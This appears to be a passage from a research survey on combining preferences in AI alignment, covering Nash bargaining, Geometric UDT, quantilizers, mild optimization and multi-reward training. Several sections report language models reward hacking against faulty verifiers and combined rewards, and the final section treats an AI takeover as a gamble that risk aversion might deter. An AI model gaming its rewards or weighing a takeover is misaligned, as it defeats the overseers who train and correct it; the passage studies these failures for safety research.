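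When labellers answer without error, nobody gains by lying under this rule, because exaggerating a preference has no effect. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few strongly prefer another, the minority can lose far more than the majority gains. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, compared with maximizing total welfare, picking a person at random and following their choice can lose an unlimited amount of welfare in the worst case.

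They tested this on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, runaway trolleys and chatbot answers, estimating each person's preferences and then calculating how each rule would affect everyone. Ordinary RLHF, maximizing the sum and choosing a person at random each left some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data worse off than a model that answers at random. The worst case didn't occur in any of the four domains, and choosing a person at random lost only a limited part of the possible welfare.

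Their remedy is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. The result is still a weighted sum, but with extra weight on people who would otherwise fall below the floor. If the floor is as high as possible, this becomes the worst-off rule. On the chatbot data, raising the floor lowered average welfare because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced the welfare of everyone else.

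Researchers also design training methods to protect groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. The paper examines whether this method still protects a minority that supplies few examples.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) quantify this difficulty in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio between the welfare of the best fixed policy and that of the learned one. Their method uses one comparison per user to train a single model that answers differently for different groups. The data it needs grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population, so protecting a group that makes up 1 percent of users takes about ten times as much data as protecting one that makes up 10 percent. In tests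 on human ratings of coffee and on ratings generated by a language model, the method lowered distortion for every group. One of the methods it outperformed, Nash learning from human feedback, is named after Nash's theory of equilibrium in games, not the Nash product.

Some researchers do train models to maximize the product. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes earlier work in which Zhong and colleagues learned a separate reward for each party from recorded comparisons, then trained one policy to maximize the product of the rewards, their sum, or the reward of the worst-off party. *GTAlign* (2025) rewards a chatbot with √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's. Its designers chose this formula partly because it falls to zero if either side gets nothing. GTAlign doesn't address how to weigh several people against each other, because its two parties are a person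 and the AI.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares the total with Nash welfare, a score based on the product, using AI agents that play games together. The researchers trained agents by several methods and picked the best settings according to each measure. In Clean Up, where the agents gather apples, the settings picked for the total produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. Those picked for Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples and a Nash welfare of 270. The second harvest was less than 4 percent smaller and much more evenly divided.

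In another game from the same research, Commons Harvest, the settings with the best Nash welfare made the agents equal by cutting their production to the level of an ordinary learning algorithm. The researchers call this the metric's failure mode. Anyone using Nash welfare to choose between AI systems would therefore need to check the total as well.

An AI doesn't always have to choose a single compromise. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sorts a robot's users into small groups with similar preferences. This gave better results than a coarser method, measured by average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the least satisfied 30 percent, and the geometric mean. Treating people differently can't solve every case, since a group on holiday together has to follow one plan.

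Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of case in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*. Developers often use a language model as a judge to score such plans, then train the AI to produce plans that score highly. The researchers took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and rewrote each one 55 times without changing its content, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order. Three leading models then scored all the versions.

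The scores of good and middling plans varied more between rewrites as groups got larger, with 1.87 times as much variance for eight people as for two. For groups of eight, the rewrites caused 2.6 times as much variance as scoring the same text repeatedly, partly because the judge's implicit weights for each person drifted. In an experiment with one of the judges, this drift moved a plan's score by an average of 14 percent of the typical spread for groups of eight, and by at least 38 percent in one case in twenty.

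Zheng and colleagues score each person's satisfaction separately and combine the scores in a weighted sum. They set the weights before the judge sees any plan, based on how much each person is likely to have to sacrifice.

An equal-weight product would remove the need to choose units, but judges' scores have no natural zero. Suppose one plan scores 8 for Alice and 2 for Bob, and another scores 5 and 3. The products are 16 and 15, so the first plan wins. If the judge's scale starts at 1 and the developer subtracts that as the fallback, the products are 7 and 8, and the second plan wins. For software that makes predictions about several groups, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) suggests using each group's result under an existing baseline system as the fallback, on the reasoning that this is what everyone gets if the groups fail to agree.

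### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

All these methods take people's preferences as given. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a mistake. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a list of choices leaves out why they made those choices. Training data also mixes different kinds of judgement. For example, a labeller who rates an answer's politeness hasn't said which answer they prefer overall. The combined preferences also may not match people's welfare or what is morally acceptable.

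Suppose Bob is spiteful and loses half a unit of utility for every unit that Alice gains from the shared machine. If Alice gets a share s of the time, his utility is now 1 − 2s, and the product of their utilities, 2s(1 − 2s), is highest when she gets a quarter of the time. Bob's spite has raised his share from half to three-quarters. The sum of their utilities also stops favouring Alice, because it is 1 for every split. A developer could exclude spiteful preferences, but would need a standard for which preferences count, and no rule for combining preferences includes one.

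Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the standard of a good assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate those standards. They prefer many AI systems with different standards to one system that serves humanity's combined preferences. Under such a standard, the AI that runs the shared machine might follow a booking policy that Alice and Bob had agreed on, regardless of Bob's feelings about Alice.

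*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also favours letting different parties set their own targets. Its researchers claim to have shown elsewhere that no single system can be fairly aligned with several parties.

Negotiated standards resemble Ngo's procedures and raise the same question of who has the power to hold out for better terms. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) accepts that a fair process might let people live with a system whose values they dispute, but argues that other sources of misalignment would remain. For example, an AI could follow an agreed booking policy badly because it had learned the policy from poor examples.

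## What should an AI do when it is unsure which values are right?

An AI with a single principal can still face rival interests, because it may not know what that principal values. The usual remedy is value learning, in which the AI starts with several hypotheses about human values and uses evidence to work out which one is right. But value learning can fail if the AI follows updateless decision theory (UDT). To fix this, Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain.

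An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, judges complete policies by the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Its observations determine which part of its policy it carries out, but they never change those probabilities.

UDT is appealing because of puzzles like the one in Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Omega, an imaginary and very reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An updateful agent recalculates with each new observation, so it refuses to pay once it sees tails, and Omega therefore gives it nothing on heads. If it considers this before the toss, it has a reason to rewrite itself as an updateless agent.

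### Puppies and rainbows

Suppose the designers of a superintelligent AI have narrowed human values down to puppies or rainbows, with even odds. Within three seconds of being switched on, the AI will know which is right, and it will then fill the universe with one or the other. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. A universe of puppies is worth only 90 if humans value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Either universe is worth nothing if humans value the other thing.

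| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to find out what humans value and then make it, so the AI behaves as though it learns even though it never updates. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a related general result, extending the standard theory of the value of information to cover refinements in an agent's values.

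In Demski's second version, each hypothesis also assigns value to outcomes in other possible worlds. Under the hypothesis that humans value puppies, puppies are worth just as much in the world where humans value rainbows, and under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows are worth just as much in the puppy world. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours, and says a researcher who writes as Diffractor discovered and named the effect.

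| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Now the AI always makes rainbows. It still finds out within three seconds what humans value, but it makes rainbows even if they value puppies. It does this only because 100 is larger than 90. If a universe of puppies were worth 110, the AI would make only puppies.

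Demski argues that values could depend on a world that doesn't exist, because one world can contain good information about another. For example, somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and a person who cares about what happens inside simulations would then care about the result. Mathematics alone may be enough, since it contains descriptions of both worlds. Designers could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy. One commenter objected to his calling the alternative "nice neighbours", because such neighbours wouldn't care if everyone around them was being tortured.

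### A bargain between hypotheses

Demski had sketched the remedy in his 2024 essay, crediting the idea to Garrabrant and Diffractor, and had left the details as an open problem. *Geometric UDT* fills them in:

1. Divide the AI's initial probabilities into hypotheses, here one for puppies and one for rainbows.
2. Take as the fallback point whatever an updateful agent would do.
3. For each policy, work out how much each hypothesis gains over the fallback.
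4. Choose the policy that maximizes the product of the gains.

In symbols, with U for utility and H for a hypothesis, the AI chooses the policy that maximizes

the product over all H of (E[U | H, policy] − E[U | H, fallback])

An updateful agent gives a hypothesis more control as the evidence for it grows. Using that agent as the fallback therefore guarantees that the true hypothesis does at least as well as it would have if humans had built an ordinary learner.

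In Demski's own example, however, bargaining can't improve on the fallback. The fallback is to make what humans value, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Turning a tenth of a universe from puppies to rainbows adds 10 for the rainbow hypothesis and takes 9 from the puppy hypothesis, and the reverse change does the opposite. No policy benefits both, so the largest possible product of their gains is zero. The AI avoids the all-rainbow outcome only because the fallback already does. The rule also ranks the fallback no higher than making rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world, since both policies score 100 and 90.

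A small change creates gains from trade. Suppose puppy-world is rainier, so that filling the universe with rainbows there is worth 200 under the rainbow hypothesis, and everything else stays the same.

| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis | Puppy hypothesis | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans value (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 | Ruled out, since the puppy hypothesis loses |
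| All puppies in rainbow-world; three-quarters rainbows in puppy-world | 150 | 112.5 | 131.25 | 50 × 22.5 = 1,125 |

Ordinary UDT makes rainbows everywhere. Under the bargain, the AI makes all its rainbows in the rainy world and, in exchange, makes puppies in the other world, which is better than the fallback under both hypotheses. The AI has to commit to this before it observes which world it is in, because once it knows it is in puppy-world, nothing it does there can lead to more puppies in rainbow-world. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the similar point that some agreements between people benefit everyone only while all sides are still uncertain about the future.

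### The honest prior and the fair prior

Because the bargained policy is Pareto-optimal, an ordinary UDT agent with some set of initial probabilities would also rank it best. Demski calls these probabilities the fair prior and distinguishes them from the honest prior, the AI's actual initial beliefs.

In the rainy example, the honest prior is 50–50, while the fair prior is about 69 percent puppies and 31 percent rainbows. At those odds, filling rainbow-world with puppies is worth 62 to the AI and filling it with rainbows is worth 31, so it makes puppies. Filling puppy-world with either one is worth 62, so the AI is willing to mix them there, although the fair prior alone doesn't determine that the mix should be exactly three-quarters rainbows.

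The AI doesn't come to believe that humans probably value puppies. When a commenter asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values, Demski answered that updateless decision theory already makes beliefs and values hard to separate, because its probabilities behave like a measure of how much the agent cares about each possible branch. Demski prefers the fair prior because an AI using the honest one can ignore the true values completely, even when the evidence for them is overwhelming.

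Demski calls the connection to Garrabrant's theory "a bit weak" because his own agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Garrabrant's doesn't. That is right as long as the AI bargains once, over complete policies for its whole future, and then acts on the fair prior. But the fair prior depends on which deals are available, giving puppies 69 percent in the rainy example and 53 percent in the original one. An AI that bargained again for each new problem would act like a different maximizer each time, and its choices across problems could violate independence, as Alice and Bob's do.

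### Where the bargain breaks down

As one commenter pointed out, Demski's formula leaves out Nash's requirement that nobody end up below the fallback. In the first version of the example, this would make the AI choose the worst policy, which is to make what humans don't value. That policy falls 100 below the fallback under one hypothesis and 90 below it under the other, and −100 × −90 = 9,000, a higher score than any other policy gets. Adding the requirement back solves this.

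Demski concedes a more serious flaw. Suppose the AI also considers two hypotheses about statues, one that humans want as many as possible and one that they want as few as possible. Whatever one hypothesis gains, the other loses, so both gain exactly zero in any deal that harms neither. The product of all the gains is then zero too, so the AI ranks the rainy-world trade no higher than the fallback, even though that trade has nothing to do with statues. Two nearly opposed hypotheses cause similar trouble.

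When two hypotheses are exact opposites, the AI could leave out of the product any hypothesis that has nothing to gain, while still refusing deals that harm it. This doesn't help if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, because every deal then harms at least one of them. Demski expects that to be common when designers use machine learning to generate the hypotheses, since such methods consider a very broad range of utility functions. He suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes the true human values. But choosing the coalition would require much of the knowledge that value learning was supposed to supply.

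Parties with exactly opposed values might also become less opposed as they work out what they want in more detail. London and Mohseni show that when several agents refine their values, zero-sum games characteristically become positive-sum, and outcomes under Nash bargaining improve for everyone. For example, two people who disagree about how many statues there should be may discover that one cares about parks and the other about pavements. The theorem is about agents that deliberate, though, and nobody has shown that it applies to a fixed list of hypotheses inside an AI.

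The result also depends on how the designer divides up the probabilities. If the rainbow hypothesis appears on the list twice, the product counts its gain twice, and the rainbow share of puppy-world rises from three-quarters to five-sixths. Demski's optional fix is to raise each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, so that two copies with half the probability each count as much as the original. Changing the units then multiplies every policy's score by the same amount without changing the choice, so a commenter was mistaken to worry that the fix would favour improbable hypotheses whenever gains are below 1.

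Whether the AI pays Omega also depends on how the designer divides the probabilities. If heads and tails belong to one hypothesis, paying raises that hypothesis's expected utility by $4,950, so the AI pays. If they are separate hypotheses, the tails hypothesis would lose $100 and get nothing in return, so the AI refuses. Demski had noted in 2024 that a branch that only loses has nothing to gain from bargaining, and guessed that it might agree to pay sometimes as part of a larger deal.

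The 2024 essay also describes a case that the finished proposal seems to leave unsolved. Suppose the AI initially thinks it is equally likely to be on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to behave updatefully. An ordinary UDT agent will refuse to pay Omega even after learning it is on Earth, for the sake of a reward from lizards that don't exist. Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is updateful behaviour, which already earns the lizards' full reward. Paying Omega on Earth would take that reward away from the Lizard World hypothesis, so the requirement that no hypothesis do worse than the fallback forbids it. Earth does no worse than it would with an updateful AI, but it doesn't get the benefits of UDT.

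### Are rainbows the right answer?

One commenter accepted the assumptions of the second example but rejected Demski's verdict. The commenter argued that if both hypotheses give all worlds equal weight, it doesn't matter which world we are in, and the AI should make only rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The commenter suspected that this policy looks wrong only because real people want to follow a good process for working out what they value, rather than estimate the odds of some ultimate right answer, and that a well-built AI would follow that process too.

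Demski replied that even odds on puppies and rainbows can mean two things. If the odds are the best description of what we want, the AI should make rainbows. If they describe our uncertainty about true values that we can't yet state, an AI that serves those true values would be best for us. Making only rainbows would then be an avoidable catastrophe if we love puppies.

The commenter replied that if both candidates for our true values also care equally about every world, the second reading becomes the same as the first. Demski then said they disagreed about whether to maximize an explicit estimate of expected utility even when another action is known to be better by our true values, whatever they are. He compared his approach to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods with guarantees that hold whatever the truth is.

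But Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are, only in comparison with the updateful fallback. Compared with always making rainbows, it is worse if humans value rainbows, since they get 100 instead of 200. It is better if they value puppies, since always making rainbows would give them nothing. In Demski's example, Geometric UDT scores 5 points lower on average, so someone who trusts the figures and cares only about the average has no reason to choose it over always making rainbows.

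A better argument for the insurance is that we may not be able to trust the figures. The 100 and the 90 come from two different accounts of what matters, and, like two people's utilities, they have no common unit. Ordinary UDT will still decide what to do with the whole universe by which number is larger. Geometric UDT gives the same answer however either hypothesis is scaled.

Another commenter proposed avoiding the problem by having the AI try to satisfy the values it observes in its own surroundings, rather than maximize them everywhere. This leads to the same result as the first example, in which learning is the better choice, but it assumes that what happens in other worlds doesn't matter to people.

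In the rainy example, if humans are nosy but the AI acts only on its own world, rainbow-lovers get 100 instead of the 150 they would get from the bargain, and puppy-lovers get 90 instead of 112.5. If humans care only about their own world but the AI follows the bargain, rainbow-lovers get a universe full of puppies, worth nothing to them, and puppy-lovers get a quarter of a universe, worth 22.5. A designer who can't tell which kind of values people have would therefore do less damage by assuming that they care only about their own world.

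## Is a geometric or logarithmic objective a milder form of optimization?

The AI in the previous section still fills universes with rainbows or puppies after its hypotheses have bargained, because it carries out the agreed policy as hard as it can. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes. *Soft optimizer*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than filling galaxies with pink cars. Logarithms and geometric averages seem like a way to do this, because both make large numbers count for less.

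### When the score and the goal come apart

Mildness matters because the goal designers can write down usually only approximates the one they have in mind. The two agree in ordinary cases but diverge at extremes, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model can answer a question in three ways. The reward is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent a score for something irrelevant.

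| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third answer has the highest reward but the lowest quality, so training that maximizes the reward will make the model always give it. Before this training, the reward seems reliable in ordinary use because the model nearly always gives one of the first two answers, and the better of those scores higher.

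The same thing happens in real training, where researchers call it reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports on training a language model against an automatic checker that made mistakes. In these runs, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent.

### Taking the logarithm

A logarithm preserves order. The logarithms of the three rewards are −0.48, −0.73 and −0.45, so the third answer still ranks first. When the outcome of every action is certain, an AI that maximizes the logarithm of a score chooses the same actions as one that maximizes the score itself. For example, an AI that values the logarithm of the number of pink cars still prefers a billion cars to a million.

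The logarithm does change choices under risk. Suppose one plan scores 40 for certain, and another has an even chance of scoring 100 or 1. The second plan's ordinary average is 50.5 but its geometric average is 10, so an AI with a logarithmic objective chooses the first plan. Some researchers want to train AIs to be risk-averse for this reason (see the next section). But risk aversion doesn't help with the third answer, because its high reward is certain.

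The logarithm also matters when the score combines several quantities. Suppose each car the AI paints pink adds 1 to its score, and the materials for each car subtract 0.01. The AI gains 0.99 from every car and never stops. If the score instead uses the logarithm of the number of pink cars, the hundredth car adds only about 0.01, so the AI stops at around 100. This is milder, but the limit depends on the deduction for materials. If the AI finds a way to reduce that deduction to 0.000001 per car, it will paint about a million cars.

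The effect of taking logarithms also depends on the scale of the score. Developers often penalize a model for straying from its original behaviour, and training balances that penalty against the reward. The third answer's reward is 0.02 higher than the first's, but the gap between their logarithms is 0.032, so taking logarithms strengthens the incentive to give the bad answer. If the developer had scored answers out of 100, the gap would be 2 before taking logarithms and still 0.032 afterwards, so taking logarithms would greatly weaken that incentive.

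*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) tests a partly logarithmic reward. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. They compared this with a version that replaced any harmlessness reward r above zero with ln(r + 1) and doubled any below zero. Another language model judged the results. Excluding ties, it preferred the partly logarithmic version 75 percent of the time on harmlessness and 52 percent on helpfulness.

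The logarithm contributed little to this benefit, most of which came from penalizing bad answers more heavily. When the researchers removed the logarithm and kept the doubled penalty, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they kept the logarithm and removed the extra penalty, helpfulness dropped severely because the model dodged questions.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off below a fixed ceiling. A logarithm also rises quickly and then slows down, but it has no ceiling.

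### Multiplying several measures

Geometric rationality is mainly about combining values, so a product of several measures is a fairer test of it than the logarithm of one. Suppose the farm AI from earlier sections can choose between two plans:

| | Crops | Wildlife | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 1 |
| Plan Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

An AI that maximizes the sum picks plan X and nearly wipes out the wildlife, while one that maximizes the product picks plan Y. Under plan X, another 0.1 for wildlife would double the product, while another 0.1 for crops would raise it by 1 percent.

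This protection weakens if one measure has no upper limit. A pesticide that raised crops to 161 and left wildlife at 0.1 would score 16.1 and beat plan Y. If a fault let the crop measure read a million, a plan could win with wildlife at 0.00002. If crops can score at most 10, however, no plan can beat Y unless wildlife scores more than 1.6. The product therefore works best on bounded scales. It also protects only the values included in it.

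Under a geometric objective, measurement errors matter most when a score is near zero. Suppose one plan scores 10 for crops and 0.2 for wildlife, and another scores 3 and 0.5. The products are 2 and 1.5, so the first plan wins. If a survey undercounts the first plan's wildlife by 0.1, its product falls to 1 and the second plan wins, although the first would still win by sum, 10.1 to 3.5. As with a committee, an AI that searches through many plans will tend to find those that are misjudged, in this case plans whose weakest measure is overestimated. And if the wildlife sensor breaks and reads zero for every plan, every product is zero, so the AI can't distinguish a plan with a record harvest from one whose harvest fails.

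Multiplying can even give a flawed measure more influence. In the example with three answers, multiplying true quality by the spurious score gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.40. The third answer now wins easily, because multiplying lowers the scores of good answers that lack the irrelevant feature.

### Multiplied rewards in training

Several recent experiments compare sums with products directly. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with two rewards. The model earned one for a correct answer and another for a response shorter than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers then combined the rewards in different ways:

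| Rule | Wrong, short | Right, long | Right, short | Solved within four attempts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 63% | 310 tokens |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 22% | 9 tokens |
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22% | 9 tokens |
| Correctness first | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 58% | 175 tokens |

When the rewards for correctness and brevity were averaged, the model learned to state a bare answer without any working, because being brief is easier than being right. Requiring both is the same as multiplying the rewards, since each is either 0 or 1. This gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but the model still learned to give bare answers, probably because a long right answer earns no reward either. Before training, only 0.3 percent of the model's responses were both right and short, so lucky guesses could easily become the main source of reward.

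The last rule also multiplies the rewards, but it gives half the full reward for a correct answer and doubles that if the answer is short. Giving brevity a smaller weight in an ordinary sum was less reliable. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the model solved only 21 percent of the problems.

Li and colleagues decide which reward should come first by training briefly on each one alone and choosing the one that changes the model least. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the chosen reward matches the true goal. If the correctness checker can be fooled, as in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, putting correctness first gives no protection.

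*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse with rewards for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the sum of the three rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting the weights, giving more to any measure that lags, fluctuates or stalls. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was 61 percent with this method, 38 percent with fixed weights and 56 percent before training. But the average format score was 70, compared with 94 for fixed weights.

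Garrabrant's version of the geometric mean averages each measure over all the responses before multiplying. It would shift the weights in a similar way, because a small gain in any measure would count in inverse proportion to that measure's current average. With accuracy at 0.09 and the other two measures at about 0.94, a gain in accuracy would count roughly ten times as much as an equal gain in format. A long correct response would still earn credit, which it doesn't when the rewards are multiplied within each response. Li and colleagues didn't include this version in their comparison, so its advantage is only a prediction.

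Multiplying the rewards within each response has worked better when they describe steps towards one result. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that handle images and text, rewarding the decision whether to reason at length, the quality of the reasoning, and the answer. Multiplying the three rewards gave a score of 49.4 on MathVision, compared with 46.1 for averaging, and gains of 2.3 and 3.1 points on two other tests. In *Trust Your Memory* (2026), which trains models to control smart homes, replacing the product with a sum lowered overall accuracy by 4.62 percent. A good response in these tasks can satisfy every reward, so multiplying them is less likely to penalize it.

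*OpenReward* (2025) reports a related failure in a model that uses tools to judge long answers. When the model earned a reward for choosing the right tool even if its judgement was wrong, it gradually developed a form of reward hacking.

*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces an arithmetic mean over the tokens in a response with a geometric one. This makes training less sensitive to outliers and keeps the model closer to its starting point. The method doesn't combine different goals, so the results don't show whether a geometric mean of several goals reduces reward hacking.

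### A small chance of zero

A geometric average is zero if any possible outcome scores zero, however unlikely that outcome is. An AI that maximizes this average would therefore choose a guaranteed score of 0.01 over a plan that scores 100 with probability 0.999999 and 0 otherwise.

This is prudent when zero means something irreversible, especially if the AI will face the same choice again. If a company repeats a gamble a hundred times, with a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy each time, it has only a 37 percent chance of staying solvent. Yet each round can look worthwhile on an ordinary average if the winnings are large enough. The caution makes little sense if zero means a failed experiment that someone can repeat.

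Nearly every real action, including doing nothing, carries some chance of a zero outcome. When every option does, a geometric objective scores them all zero, and the AI has no basis for choosing between them. In the pink car example, if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a plan with a 99.99 percent chance of success scores the same as one that is certain to fail. The absolute rule against killing, discussed in the section on vetoes, causes a similar problem.

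Designers could replace zero with a small positive number, but the AI's behavior then depends on which number they choose. Suppose a plan has a 99 percent chance of scoring 100 and a 1 percent chance of ruin, and the alternative is a guaranteed 40. If ruin counts as 0.001, the plan's geometric average is 89 and the AI accepts it. If ruin counts as 10⁻⁴⁰, the average is 38 and the AI refuses.

With the lower number, the AI would also give up about 9 percent of its score to cut the chance of ruin from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. Such an AI might put enormous effort into preventing unlikely disasters, which is far from mild. Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the logarithm with a straight line for low rewards, which keeps their penalty finite.

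### Satisficers

Giving the AI a goal it can finish is simpler, but can still leave it with more to do. *Soft optimizer* gives the example of an AI that scores 1 once at least one car is pink, and 0 otherwise. The AI still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, so it might turn everything it can reach into pink cars in case it has misjudged the first one.

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set level, such as 0.95, so it could paint one car and stop. It could equally choose the plan that uses up the galaxies, or build a maximizer to do the job. In the example with three answers, a satisficer that accepts any reward of at least 0.6 could give the first answer or the third, with no preference between them.

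Thresholds can still help when extreme behaviour has drawbacks for the agent choosing it. A commenter on Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gave the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. With a pass mark instead of a sliding scale, good teachers who care about learning have less reason to teach to the test, because they expect to pass anyway, though bad teachers will still do it.

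*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and argues that safety researchers should put much more effort into AI that doesn't maximize any objective.

### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced at MIRI in 2015, has a guarantee that neither logarithms nor satisficing can give. Designers start with a distribution of behaviour they trust, such as what people would do in the same situation. The AI ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' original relative probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses the example of an AI that is supposed to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

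Suppose the designers trust the original language model in the example with three answers, and rank its answers by reward:

| Rule | Chance of the third answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.40 |

The quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If some actions carry a hidden cost that the score leaves out, then

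expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the trusted behaviour

For the top 10 percent, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the trusted behaviour. The designers need to know only that ten times the trusted behaviour's expected cost would be acceptable, not which actions are costly.

Taylor also proved that no other method that reaches the same expected score can guarantee a lower hidden cost. Carey explains that a common alternative, maximizing the score minus a penalty for unusual actions, has no such guarantee because it tends to settle on one action, which may carry all the hidden cost. A logarithm or a product has the same weakness, since neither refers to trusted behaviour.

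The guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Carey shows that if the hidden harm has a limit and the hidden benefits don't, maximizing can be better. If hidden harms and benefits could both be unlimited, only exact imitation of the trusted behaviour gives a guarantee. He thinks this case fits a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions could have consequences far into the future.

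Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. If the AI picks from its top 10 percent of actions three times in a row, a harmful sequence of three actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Choosing a whole plan avoids this but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

According to *Soft optimizer*, a quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to replace itself with a maximizer, because doing so would narrow the range of outcomes too much. The same reluctance means it will tend to miss good long-term outcomes that are very unlikely under the trusted behaviour.

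*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a heap of apples that has one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but selecting hard for the wrong feature might leave only rotten ones to choose from. It also raises the problem of where to get trusted distributions. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but it offers little guidance on tasks no human can do.

*Quantilization*, the Alignment Forum community's summary, describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion of Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, a co-author said that training a quantilizer is an open problem. Approximating one is easier. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested drawing several actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best. With ten draws, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it is under the trusted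 distribution, and the third answer comes up 18 percent of the time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance as a safety measure, because it holds back the AI's planning on every task, including those where its goal is sound. It suggests limiting the planning horizon instead, which can avoid some reward hacking without hurting performance over shorter periods. The objection to limiting optimization is strongest when developers can check the stated goal, because when they can't, optimizing harder may not improve performance at all. In the example, the top-50-percent quantilizer's answers were on average more than twice as good as the maximizer's.

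## Would a risk-averse AI prefer a deal to a takeover?

A takeover attempt is a gamble in which an AI might win nearly everything or lose whatever it has. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra unit of money or computing power is worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If its goals turned out to be wrong, people could pay it to cooperate, and a small payment would often be enough.

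An AI can have a use for money without valuing it for its own sake. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could use money to buy them. Developers would still try to give AIs good goals, with risk aversion as a failsafe in case that didn't work.

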